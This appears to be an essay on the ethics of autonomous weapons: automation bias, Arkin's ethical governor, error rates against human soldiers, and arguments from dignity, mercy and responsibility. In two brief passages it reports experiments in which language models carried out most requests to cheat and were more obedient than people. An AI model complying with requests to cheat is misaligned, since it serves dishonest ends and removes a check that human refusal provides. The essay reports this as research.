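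Critics say the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to bind anyone. A government could sign a treaty that requires such control and then declare that its existing practice qualifies. Experts also use the term inconsistently. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) equates it with having a person in the loop, which is much less than its advocates require. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise.

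Defenders can reply that the laws of war already depend on words like "excessive", and that a fixed number would be worse. Thirty minutes is far too long when a missile is approaching a ship, and may be too short before bombing a block of flats. This is a good reason to keep a number out of a treaty, but states could still agree on things an inspector could check, such as how many targets each reviewer handles, whether reviewers see the original video, and how often they catch false targets planted among the real ones. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2025 text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons that asks for measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which leaves an inspector little to check.

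### What reduces automation bias?

Training may help people resist bad advice from an AI. The West Point cadets, whose courses cover both AI and military decision-making, were less than half as likely as the public to follow it. But they were also better at identifying the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. The analysis allowed for this difference, but it can't show that training was the cause. The results from the nine countries also suggest that a short introduction to AI could make people rely on it more, since those with a moderate background in AI relied on it most.

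Telling people how reliable an adviser is has had mixed results. Cadets followed well-tested advisers nearly twice as often as advisers still in training, while comparable members of the public followed both about equally often. Most people deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it told them it was fallible. The "85 per cent" label on the digger shows how uncertain the machine is about that target, but none of these experiments gave people such information for each target.

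A common proposal is to ask for a person's own judgment before they hear the machine's, because someone who has committed to an answer might defend it. This did not work well enough in Holbrook's experiments, where everyone answered before hearing the robot and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. Answering first may still have helped somewhat, since the experiments had no group that heard the robot first for comparison.

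Other ways of making people think harder have had some success. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance on AI in a task of planning healthy meals. A military version could impose a pause before the advice appears, or show the advice only on request. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output independently, and that poorly designed explanations can increase misplaced trust. For the digger, an independent check might mean watching earlier footage of the field or calling a local unit. If each check took half an hour, 400 targets a day would again require 25 reviewers.

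## Could a robot kill wrongly less often than a soldier?

People's habit of deferring to machines would matter less if the machines made fewer deadly mistakes than people do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that one day they could. He expects such robots to obey the laws of war more often than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

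A soldier can kill wrongly by murdering someone he knows is a civilian, by mistaking a civilian for a fighter, or by accepting too many bystander deaths. Most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers concerns deliberate abuse. A robot is more likely to misidentify people or underestimate the harm to bystanders, so it could commit no murders and still kill more civilians than a soldier would.

### Arkin's argument

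The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers abuse and kill civilians, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A robot has none of these emotions. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unclear who someone is, even if that means losing the robot.
3. Future robots may have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources, faster.
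4. Engineers can build the laws of war into a robot as limits on when it may fire.
5. Such a robot could therefore break those laws less often than a soldier.

Arkin adds that robots wouldn't be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. He also suggests that a robot working beside soldiers could report their abuses, and that its presence alone might prevent some.

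The point about self-protection is persuasive, but it supports remote operation as much as autonomy. A Reaper crew in Nevada can also wait without risking their lives. Arkin answers that distance produces "numbed killing", but the research on drone crews suggests that many are far from numb. An autonomous weapon therefore has to do better than a remote crew, not just a frightened infantryman.

Emotions also explain only some war crimes. Arkin's own list of causes includes unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot wouldn't feel that pressure, but its commander might, and could respond by setting every robot in the brigade to fire at a lower level of certainty.

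### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on MHAT-IV, the 2006 Army survey that Shay used to argue against armed robots. The survey team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008).

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
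| Agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The torture figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the other figures appear in Arkin's article. Roughly 10 per cent of troops admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, which supports the first step of Arkin's argument.

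Some of the numbers are uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports from the same survey that 44 per cent of soldiers, not 55, would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian. It also reports that 13 per cent of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, so "about 10 per cent" looks too low for soldiers. The troops' own admissions contradict the Army's acting surgeon general, who said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, according to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

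None of these percentages measures how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians, which is the bigger problem for Arkin. Someone who kicks a prisoner or smashes a door may be more likely to shoot a civilian, but the survey can't show how much more likely. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had taken part in murdering civilians. That figure doesn't show how common such murders were, because it combines witnesses with killers and a whole platoon can witness one murder.

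Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. Warner and colleagues evaluated an ethics course for a brigade in Iraq, in which officers spent 60 to 90 minutes leading discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the course, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0 per cent of 421 afterwards. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from a fall in violence in Iraq, since heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. But if an hour or so of discussion can achieve even part of this, robots should have to outperform well-trained soldiers rather than the soldiers of 2006.

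### The ethical governor

With funding from the Army, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built a prototype of the software that would keep a robot within the law. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and makes four checks:

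1. **Identification.** The robot's sensors supply a category, such as "combatant", and a level of certainty. The certainty has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor blocks the attack if it would break even one coded rule, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
3. **Orders.** The mission's rules must positively require an attack on this kind of target. Otherwise the robot holds fire.
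4. **Civilian harm.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a weaker weapon, and it blocks the attack if none will do.

The researchers tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

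The attack near the taxi was permissible only because of a table the researchers had filled in themselves. It ranks targets from 1 to 5 by military importance and sets how much civilian harm is allowed at each rank: none at 1, "low" at 2, "medium" at 3 and 4, and "high" at 5. The convoy was a 2, and the possible deaths in the taxi counted as low. The researchers call these values purely hypothetical, but a real governor would need a similar table, and someone would have to decide how many deaths count as "low".

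### The digger and the governor

Suppose the robot's software labels the person digging by the road a bomb-planter with 85 per cent certainty. The threshold is 80, so the identification check passes. No hospital or cemetery is nearby, so no prohibition on those grounds applies. The rule against attacking civilians doesn't protect the person either, because the software has already classed them as a fighter. The third check also passes, because the mission's rules require attacks on bomb-planters.

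The family is asleep thirty metres away, or about 100 feet. The prototype uses an assumed distance within which each weapon can hurt civilians: 20 feet for a Hellfire missile and 2,000 feet for a 500-pound bomb. If the rules allowed no civilian harm, it would reject the bomb but approve the missile. If the missile's fragments can fly 100 feet, the family could die even though the governor had applied every rule correctly.

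If the digger is a farmer, the governor has approved killing an innocent man without breaking any of its rules. The governor's designers call accurate identification a major assumption of their research, and Arkin lists telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

Even accurate software could kill mostly farmers if bomb-planters are rare. Suppose 1,000 people dig beside a district's roads one summer, and 20 of them are planting bombs while the rest are farmers. Software that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group would mark 19 bomb-planters and 49 farmers, so 72 per cent of those marked would be farmers. With a stricter threshold, it might mark only 1 per cent of the farmers, about 10 people, but also only 14 of the 20 bomb-planters. The 6 it missed could kill soldiers or farmers.

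A soldier with the same error rates would do no better. Holding fire can allow a bombing, so a commander who sets the threshold decides how many farmers to risk to stop one more bomb. With the governor, someone at least has to write that decision down, so a lawyer could inspect it beforehand, unlike a threshold that exists only in a sergeant's head.

### Recognition, context and deception

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long doubted that machines can make the identifications that Arkin's design requires. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) quotes him as saying that cameras, radars and other sensors might "tell us that something is human, but they could not tell us much else".

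Software can now recognise much more than a human shape, so this claim is out of date if taken literally. But recognising a rifle or a shovel doesn't show whether someone is a lawful target, because a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his family and someone planting a bomb may carry a shovel. An officer may know that water reaches a village only on Tuesday nights, which could explain why a farmer is out digging then. A robot could use that fact too, but only if someone had recorded it.

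*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies that the difficulty depends on the task. A missile used where there are only tanks and cars needs to tell one from the other, whereas a robot guarding a checkpoint needs much finer judgment. The article also argues that a drone with Arkin's safeguards would not have fired by itself on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US forces attacked in 2015. This is plausible only if someone had loaded the hospital's coordinates or the drone had recognised a red cross on the roof.

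Enemies will also try to trick the software. Fighters who learn that a robot never fires near cemeteries can meet in cemeteries. They exploit soldiers' restraint in similar ways, but soldiers may notice the pattern after a week, and different soldiers fall for different tricks. If ten thousand drones run the same software, a disguise that fools one will probably fool them all until someone updates the software.

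Public evidence from recent wars is mostly about speed. Brennan's figures for the 2026 war with Iran, for example, don't show how often the software misidentified something. The closest thing to an error rate for identifying people is the roughly 10 per cent reported for Lavender in Gaza. That figure rests on anonymous sources, and Lavender worked from intelligence records rather than a weapon's camera. The West Point experiment doesn't provide an error rate for the AI either, because it tested the cadets, and the researchers controlled whether the AI's advice was right.

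Because no rulebook covers every situation, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes training robots on examples until they acquire something like moral habits. Arkin objects that operators couldn't predict such a robot's behaviour and that it couldn't properly justify its choices. The article replies that people are unpredictable too, and often make up their reasons afterwards. Human moral judgment can also be unsteady, as it was for the cadets who changed their answers about sacrificing civilians whenever an adviser did.

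Today's language models make this proposal more realistic, since they can discuss proportionality at length. But good answers to written dilemmas would be weak evidence about combat, because the description usually states who is a civilian and how many people will die, which a weapon would have to work out from its sensors. A model that reasons well about the law could also still follow an unlawful order. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, language models carried out most requests to cheat.

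### A duty to protect soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends unmanned weapons on different grounds. Under his principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance*, 2022), commanders who order a justified act must avoid exposing their soldiers to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. So a commander must use a drone if it can do the job as well as a piloted aircraft.

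Strawser does not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thinks the objections to them outweigh it. Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. He thinks commanders should also spare soldiers psychological harm and guilt, and that autonomous weapons could do so once they obey the laws of war as reliably as weapons under human control. He adds that a robot can use non-lethal force more often, because no one dies if it is destroyed. It could, for example, drive up to the digger and shine a light on the hole.

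The duty to prevent deaths among soldiers adds little to the case for autonomy when a drone's crew is already in Nevada. It matters more for quadcopter pilots, who may have to stay within 20 kilometres of their targets and so within range of enemy weapons. A drone that selected its own targets could let them withdraw. A longer-range radio link or a relay aircraft could also do this while leaving the choice of targets to people, provided the enemy can't jam the signal.

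Strawser's principle also forbids means that violate justice or make the world worse, so it can't justify protecting soldiers by killing more farmers. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of just war, goes further and requires soldiers to accept some extra danger to spare civilians. Olsthoorn doubts that this rules out drones, since flying a piloted aircraft low just to prove one's courage could endanger both the crew and the civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, judge a weapon mainly by whether it redistributes risk fairly, and think some killer robots would meet that standard. None of these views establishes how many civilians the robots would kill.

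### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would require people and robots to face the same missions. A drone that watches a house for days will probably make fewer mistakes than a patrol under fire, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. *Friend of Humans* (2015) reports that NATO used about 7,700 precision-guided weapons in the 2011 Libyan war and that a UN inquiry concluded that 60 civilians had died, or one for every 128 weapons. By Olsthoorn's account, NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo killed about 500 civilians. Neither figure is evidence about autonomous weapons, and the difference between them could reflect better weapons, different targets, different rules or less complete counting.

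The human error rate has to include the times soldiers held fire. If soldiers see 200 people digging suspiciously and shoot four, two of whom are farmers, they are wrong in half of their shootings but wrongly kill only 1 per cent of the people they suspect. Military records are more likely to cover the four shootings than the 196 decisions not to shoot. The robot should also be compared with remote crews and with officers who use the same software as advice. A robot that errs less often than an exhausted patrol but more often than a rested remote crew is not the best choice if the crew is available.

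Investigators would have to count deaths caused by soldiers and by robots in the same way, and should not take the attacker's word for who was a fighter. If the military classes a dead man as a bomb-planter because the software did, the software will never seem to make a mistake. After the 2019 raid in Syria, for example, the US military rejected Barakat's claim to be a farm labourer, so a study that relied only on military records would count no error.

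Finally, the comparison has to cover the total number of wrongful deaths as well as the rate. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly kill two people. If robots are half as likely to kill wrongly but carry out three times as many attacks, they will wrongly kill three. Olsthoorn similarly points out that a drone strike can kill fewer civilians than the same strike by a piloted aircraft, but more than no strike at all.

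No public data seem to meet this standard. Autonomous weapons could plausibly already make fewer mistakes than people in narrow tasks, such as identifying warships far from civilian traffic, but there is no good evidence that they could do so when judging people like the digger. Some critics would object to letting them kill even if they made fewer mistakes. Researchers could begin part of the comparison without using weapons, by showing soldiers, drone crews and software the same recorded footage from cases in which investigators later established who the people were. They would also have to test the software against new deceptions, and wrongful killings may be too rare for a small test to reveal.

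Arkin's governor could be useful even if robots never choose their own targets. The same checks could block a pilot's shot at a hospital, or at least require a second officer to approve it. They might prevent another strike like the one on the Kunduz hospital, but they would not save a farmer if both the pilot and the software misidentified him as someone planting a bomb. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he received "little or no feedback" after handing in the project.

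## Is something lost if no human decides, even when the outcome is as good?

Suppose engineers build a robot that kills wrongly no more often than a soldier does. An army can post either this robot or a lieutenant beside the road where the digger is at work. Over a year, either one would stop the same number of bombs and kill the same number of farmers by mistake. Many people would still prefer the lieutenant. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on a preference for humans, and that this preference is mistaken.

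In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to judging robots against human soldiers' record. Soldiers can choose not to kill civilians deliberately or carelessly, so he thinks it is reasonable to demand that they never do, even though they often fall short. An officer can't excuse killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other units kill three. He is right about murder and negligence, but nobody can reasonably demand that a soldier never make an honest mistake in the dark. For honest mistakes, it seems fair to require only that robots match soldiers' record.

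### Dignity

In a 2013 UN report, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a well-known case for a human decision. He assumed for the sake of argument that robots could obey the laws of war and save lives on average, and asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might still be wrong in itself.

People let machines settle matters of observation, such as whether a ball was out, but not grave matters of value, such as a verdict in court. Killing is at least as grave, so Heyns thought a person should decide whether to kill and bear the moral burden of each death. A machine can't do this, because it has no morality and no life to lose. If that makes killing by machine wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify it. Such killing would wrong enemy fighters too, so the robot would wrong the digger even if he were burying a bomb.

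The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cites, argued in 2012 that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force, and that any death without one is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the weapon. Heyns (2017) called such killing "death by algorithm" and added that its victims cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even if the appeal would fail.

But older weapons also kill people whom no one has considered individually. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a soldier who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the men there, or none, and nobody may ever know why it killed one and not another. A commander who programs a robot to attack enemy fighters has likewise decided that they may die, and it is hard to see why letting the robot determine which of them are killed should be more insulting than leaving that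 to the shell. Sparrow makes a similar point about cruise missiles, whose launch officers rarely know who is at the target, and about landmines, which kill whoever sets them off.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) answers that soldiers who fire blindly at a suspected position still understand what it means to kill someone. The officer who launches the robot understands this too, but approves a whole night's deaths in advance, whereas a mortar crew attacks one place at one moment. A landmine is worse still, since it may kill someone years after it is laid. Heyns accepts the comparison and counts his objection among the reasons for banning landmines.

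Sparrow tries to rescue the argument with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. Convention partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Surveys show widespread hostility to killer robots, so Sparrow concludes that using them would also express contempt.

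This makes the argument depend on attitudes that could change as robots become familiar. Leveringhaus also warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. People may dislike killer robots mainly because they expect them to make terrible mistakes, and survey results could support Sparrow's view only if they ruled out that explanation.

An absolute rule could also lead to more deaths. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects to the view that these weapons should be rejected even if they would kill fewer civilians. If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people and robots would wrongly kill 60, 40 more people would die under the rule so that a human, rather than a robot, kills the other 60.

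The farmers might choose the robots. Sparrow discusses a report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He gives this preference little weight because people who must choose between two threats aren't freely consenting to either. That is a good reason to deny that the preference justifies the strikes, but the preference is still evidence of which threat they think wrongs them less.

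Heyns's more modest objection holds up better. He argues that delegation removes human deliberation where it was feasible. An officer watching the digger could spend ten minutes thinking about whether to kill this particular person, but nobody will if a robot is working from a profile. How much this matters depends on what the officer would have done with the time. The loss is small if he would have approved the strike in 20 seconds, and there is none if a missile is about to hit his ship. Losing that deliberation could reasonably decide the choice between two equally accurate options, but it probably wouldn't outweigh 40 lives.

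Heyns also expected human decisions to do good in the long run. He wrote that after the two world wars, people who had personally made the central military decisions founded the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had since passed without another global war. But those leaders had decided on campaigns and bombing raids, not individual shots, and leaders would still make those decisions if robots did the shooting. Nuclear weapons explain the absence of a third world war at least as plausibly.

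### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) considers the killer's motives. It describes a soldier who never breaks the laws of war but enlisted because he hates the enemy's race and wants to kill them, and another who is a sociopath and feels nothing about killing. Most people would rather their country sent neither, even if both killed only lawful targets.

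The three philosophers infer that a killing can be morally defective because of the reasons behind it. An autonomous weapon selects whom to kill but can't act for moral reasons, so its killings would always have this defect. Deploying thousands of these weapons would resemble a policy of recruiting sociopaths, which is worse than failing to screen out a few.

Many human soldiers don't have especially good reasons for fighting either. A conscript may fight only to avoid prison, and volunteers may fight for pay or for their friends. But a conscript who sees that the man in front of him is about to kill someone can shoot for that reason, even if it isn't why he is in the army.

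The comparison with bombs is harder to answer. A bomb has no reasons for killing, but nobody minds, because the person who drops it does. Purves and his colleagues would say that an autonomous weapon chooses its victims and a bomb doesn't. But if the robot merely applies a commander's profile, the reason for the killing is presumably the commander's, and protecting a convoy is a good reason. The objection is strong only if the robot does something more like choosing. But Sparrow points out that the more defenders of these weapons praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool.

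A deeper disagreement concerns what makes killing in war permissible. Leveringhaus distinguishes a tradition in which this depends on the killer's intentions from one in which it depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. On the second view, a robot may kill a man who is burying a bomb, but even the most conscientious officer wrongs an innocent farmer by shooting him.

The sociopath example may also be misleading. People may be uneasy about him because they expect him to do something dreadful when nobody is watching, even though the example rules this out. If some unease remains, it supports only a weak objection to autonomous weapons. Purves and his colleagues allow that other reasons, such as significantly fewer mistakes, can outweigh it. They accept that the objection applies to a landmine able to tell fighters from civilians and not to an ordinary mine, but that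 the more discriminating mine would be better at sparing civilians. If the robot and the lieutenant had identical records, the argument would favour using the lieutenant, but the risk to the lieutenant's life would probably matter more.

### Mercy and the power to refuse

Leveringhaus thinks the main loss is the ability to refuse. Soldiers have often held their fire even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon that has picked a target will carry out its programming. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but killing is rarely desirable even when permitted, and pity can be a good reason not to do it. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, adds that people have sometimes done the right thing by breaking a bad rule or disobeying an order. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would be unable to exceed it.

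This argument shows that the original comparison leaves out mercy, because the only deaths it counts are unlawful ones. Suppose 20 people come to plant bombs. Soldiers kill 15 of them but see that the other five are frightened teenagers whom a militia has forced into it, and drive them off with warning shots. The robot kills all 20. Neither the soldiers nor the robot killed a farmer or let a bomb go off, so their records look the same, but the robot killed five more people.

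The freedom to disobey also allows cruelty that no robot would set out to commit on its own. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman recounts the case of Steven Green, an American private whose unit deployed to Iraq in 2005. Green and three other soldiers slipped away from their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister.

We are assuming that the soldiers' record is as good as the robot's. Crimes like Green's are already part of that record, so they shouldn't count twice. They do matter if robots could prevent them without making more mistakes of their own. We would then need to know whether soldiers spare more people through mercy than they murder, and nobody seems to have counted either.

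Heller doubts that mercy makes war more humane. Sparing a lawful target can have bad consequences, since a teenager who runs away tonight may come back with another bomb tomorrow. Compassion is also biased, so a soldier may spare a boy who reminds him of his brother and shoot one who doesn't.

Engineers could program a robot to always fire a warning shot first, or never to attack anyone who looks under sixteen, and it might then spare more people than soldiers do. But someone would have to think of every exception in advance, and a militia that learned of the age limit could send more children into combat.

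A soldier who refuses an unlawful order is harder to replace. Heyns warned that governments could use robots against their own people, because robots don't question their commanders. Language models were also more obedient than people in Köbis and colleagues' cheating experiments. A government that needs soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and that check on its power may be the most valuable thing human soldiers provide. Heyns also mentions that obedient robots would have the advantage of not staging coups.

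Leveringhaus accepts that older technology has already weakened the power to refuse. NATO pilots over Kosovo dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw, although each still had to decide to press the button. He also accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up this power. He concludes only that those who want to remove people from the decision bear the burden of proof, and that the humanitarian gain must be large.

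### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, think supporters of autonomous weapons worry about the wrong kind of atrocity. Arkin's robots are meant to prevent killings by angry or frightened soldiers, but people have also killed in vast numbers coldly and by procedure. In the Boer War, British forces swept the countryside and measured success by a weekly "bag" of guerrillas killed, captured and wounded. American commanders in Vietnam used the body count, which gave soldiers a reason to treat anyone in peasant clothes as an enemy. The Nazis sorted camp prisoners with coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz say autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, but they see a similar process in them.

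Renic and Schwarz explain the process with a 1973 theory by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. He argued that people lose their inhibitions about killing when an authority approves it, when routine leaves few moments for moral doubts, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to encourage all three, because operators will defer to software they don't understand, follow a procedure instead of making decisions, and see the target only as a pattern in data. They conclude that restraint will weaken, both in how armies treat their targets and in the people who do the killing.

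However, people ran all of these earlier systems. Officers set the quotas and soldiers filled them, so having a human decide on each killing was not enough to prevent it. Heller complains that the two scholars assume war is more humane when humans fight it. The two scholars concede that human judgment often fails and that the laws of war exist partly for this reason, but they claim that people can at least notice that they should stop.

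The US drone campaign offers evidence for both sides. Officials at first said the strikes targeted confirmed, high-level terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz argue that the standards slipped as killing became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". People were operating the drones throughout. But Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had imposed reforms, and the public knows about the word "selector" because an insider talked to a journalist. A fully automated campaign would have fewer people who could object or talk.

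This argument is largely a prediction about consequences, unlike the arguments from dignity and right reasons. If a government gradually widens its definition of a fighter, a robot could apply each new definition perfectly and kill more people each month without anyone recording a mistake. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether armies loosen their targeting criteria after they automate.

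If routine weakens restraint, it would do so even when a human approves every strike that a machine suggests. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of operators who approve as many as 80 targets an hour with systems like Maven. At that rate, they have 45 seconds for each target.

### The responsibility gap

In 2007, Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully without anyone being to blame. He thought that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the killing in it, so weapons that make this impossible should be illegal. He argued by ruling out each candidate for blame. Suppose the robot by the road shoots a farmer because his hoe looked like part of a bomb.

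**The programmer** didn't intend this and may have been unable to foresee it, because the weapon's behaviour depends on what it has learned and where the army sends it. If she warned the army that it would sometimes pick the wrong target, blaming her seems unfair. Heyns adds that many people help to build such a weapon, and that probably none of them understands how all the parts interact.

**The commander** told the robot to guard the road but didn't choose the farmer as a target. Commanders are legally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a robot doesn't plan crimes, and the commander may not understand its software well enough to predict what it will do.

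**The machine** is not a moral agent, so punishing it would be pointless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests designing military robots to respond to human blame so that their errors can be corrected. This might prevent another death like the farmer's, but his family would still have no one to hold to account.

Sparrow's critics mostly attack the step about the commander. Leveringhaus says Sparrow is too quick to excuse the people who deploy the weapon, because they know it may do things nobody foresaw and expose others to that risk anyway. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame when it bites a child, even if he couldn't have known which one. Miller (2025) likewise holds politicians and commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this would share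 the responsibility.

Schieman uses the Green case to show that armies already share blame in this way. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. On one form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Green was guilty of the murders, but his leaders were also to blame for keeping him on duty. By the same reasoning, a commander is to blame for sending out a robot he has good reason to distrust.

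These replies are less helpful when everyone has been careful. Suppose the robot did well in honest tests, the commander used it exactly as intended, and it still shot the farmer. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true when a careful soldier makes a reasonable mistake or a well-made bomb misses its target.

Having fewer people to blame isn't necessarily bad, either. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people, three through murder or recklessness and seven by honest mistake, while robots wrongly kill ten despite everyone's best efforts. In the second case there are fewer people to punish only because fewer people did wrong. It would be strange to prefer the first case because a court could convict someone.

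Blame also makes people careful, and losing that effect is the more serious worry. If officers learn that nobody gets into trouble for what a robot does, they may use robots for their riskiest attacks, and the robots' record would then get worse. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before the weapon is used, recording what it does, and reviewing the footage of every killing, whoever the victim was. Enemark warns that naming someone in advance could merely create a scapegoat who had no way to understand the software or intervene. For the arrangement to be fair, that person would need the test results and the authority to refuse to use the weapon.

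A government can also take responsibility when no individual can. Leveringhaus notes that the United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales in a shooting rampage after he left his base without permission. Compensation can't replace a conviction, but the case shows that a state can take responsibility for deaths its commanders never ordered.

Sparrow has since become less confident. In *Robots and Respect*, he says his argument probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy, and that at least some weapons in development arguably just transmit their commanders' intentions. The moral gap therefore looks small for any weapon armies are likely to have soon. The legal gap may be larger, because the rules on command responsibility deal with subordinates who commit crimes, and Heyns thought those rules might need amending.

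### Which weapons do the arguments rule out?

| Argument | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Autonomous weapons aimed at objects | Older weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Applies | Applies if there are people inside or nearby | Landmines, and to some extent shells and long-range missiles |
| Right reasons | Applies | Applies if people die | Not bombs or ordinary mines, which don't select anyone |
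| Mercy | Applies most strongly | Applies if a person might have called off the attack | Landmines, and to some extent high-altitude bombing |
| Systematic killing | Applies | Applies weakly | Body counts, drone campaigns and rapid approval of targets |
| Responsibility gap | Applies if the weapon is unpredictable | Applies if the weapon is unpredictable | Mostly not, because people can predict what they will do |

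Many critics want to treat weapons aimed at people differently from weapons aimed at objects. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, rather than military vehicles, and on any that people can't meaningfully control. The ICRC also wants to ban those aimed at people, and it thinks ethical concerns might limit weapons aimed at objects too if those weapons put lives at risk.

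The distinction between targeting tanks and targeting people is sensible in practice but hard to justify by appeal to dignity. A tank has a crew of three or four, and a robot that destroys it kills them without anyone having considered them individually. If a machine may not kill a fighter unless a human has decided on his death, it is unclear why it may kill a tank crew without such a decision. A better reason to treat the two differently is that software can recognise a tank more reliably than a fighter, so it is less likely to attack the wrong target.

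Mercy supports the distinction somewhat better. An observer is more likely to find a reason to spare a lone person with a shovel than a tank that is firing. But weapons aimed at objects can also kill people whom an observer would have spared. The Harpy attacks radars, for example, and Enemark says it apparently can't always be called off if someone walks up to the radar.

The arguments are weakest against a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, because missiles carry no people. But if the weapon shoots down an airliner by mistake, the passengers' families will still want to know who is responsible.

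## How much can be learned about a weapon before it is used?

Whether a commander is to blame for a robot's mistake depends partly on what he could have known before he sent it out. Tests can show fairly well whether the machine works. They show less about how soldiers will behave once they have it, and very little about how enemies and civilians will respond.

The software in the robot that watches the road for people planting bombs might misidentify a hoe as part of a bomb. Engineers can look for such technical faults in simulations and on a test range, where they can repeat a scene thousands of times. Operators might also change their behaviour, checking every alert in the first week and hardly any by the third month. To detect that change, testers need ordinary crews, long exercises and some deliberate errors, because a hand-picked crew on a two-day trial will probably keep checking.

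The weapon can also have wider effects on tactics, enemies and civilians. People who plant bombs might start working in daylight among farmers. Farmers might stop watering at night and lose their crops, even if the robot never fires. War games in which someone plays the enemy can suggest such responses, but armies mostly discover them by using the weapon.

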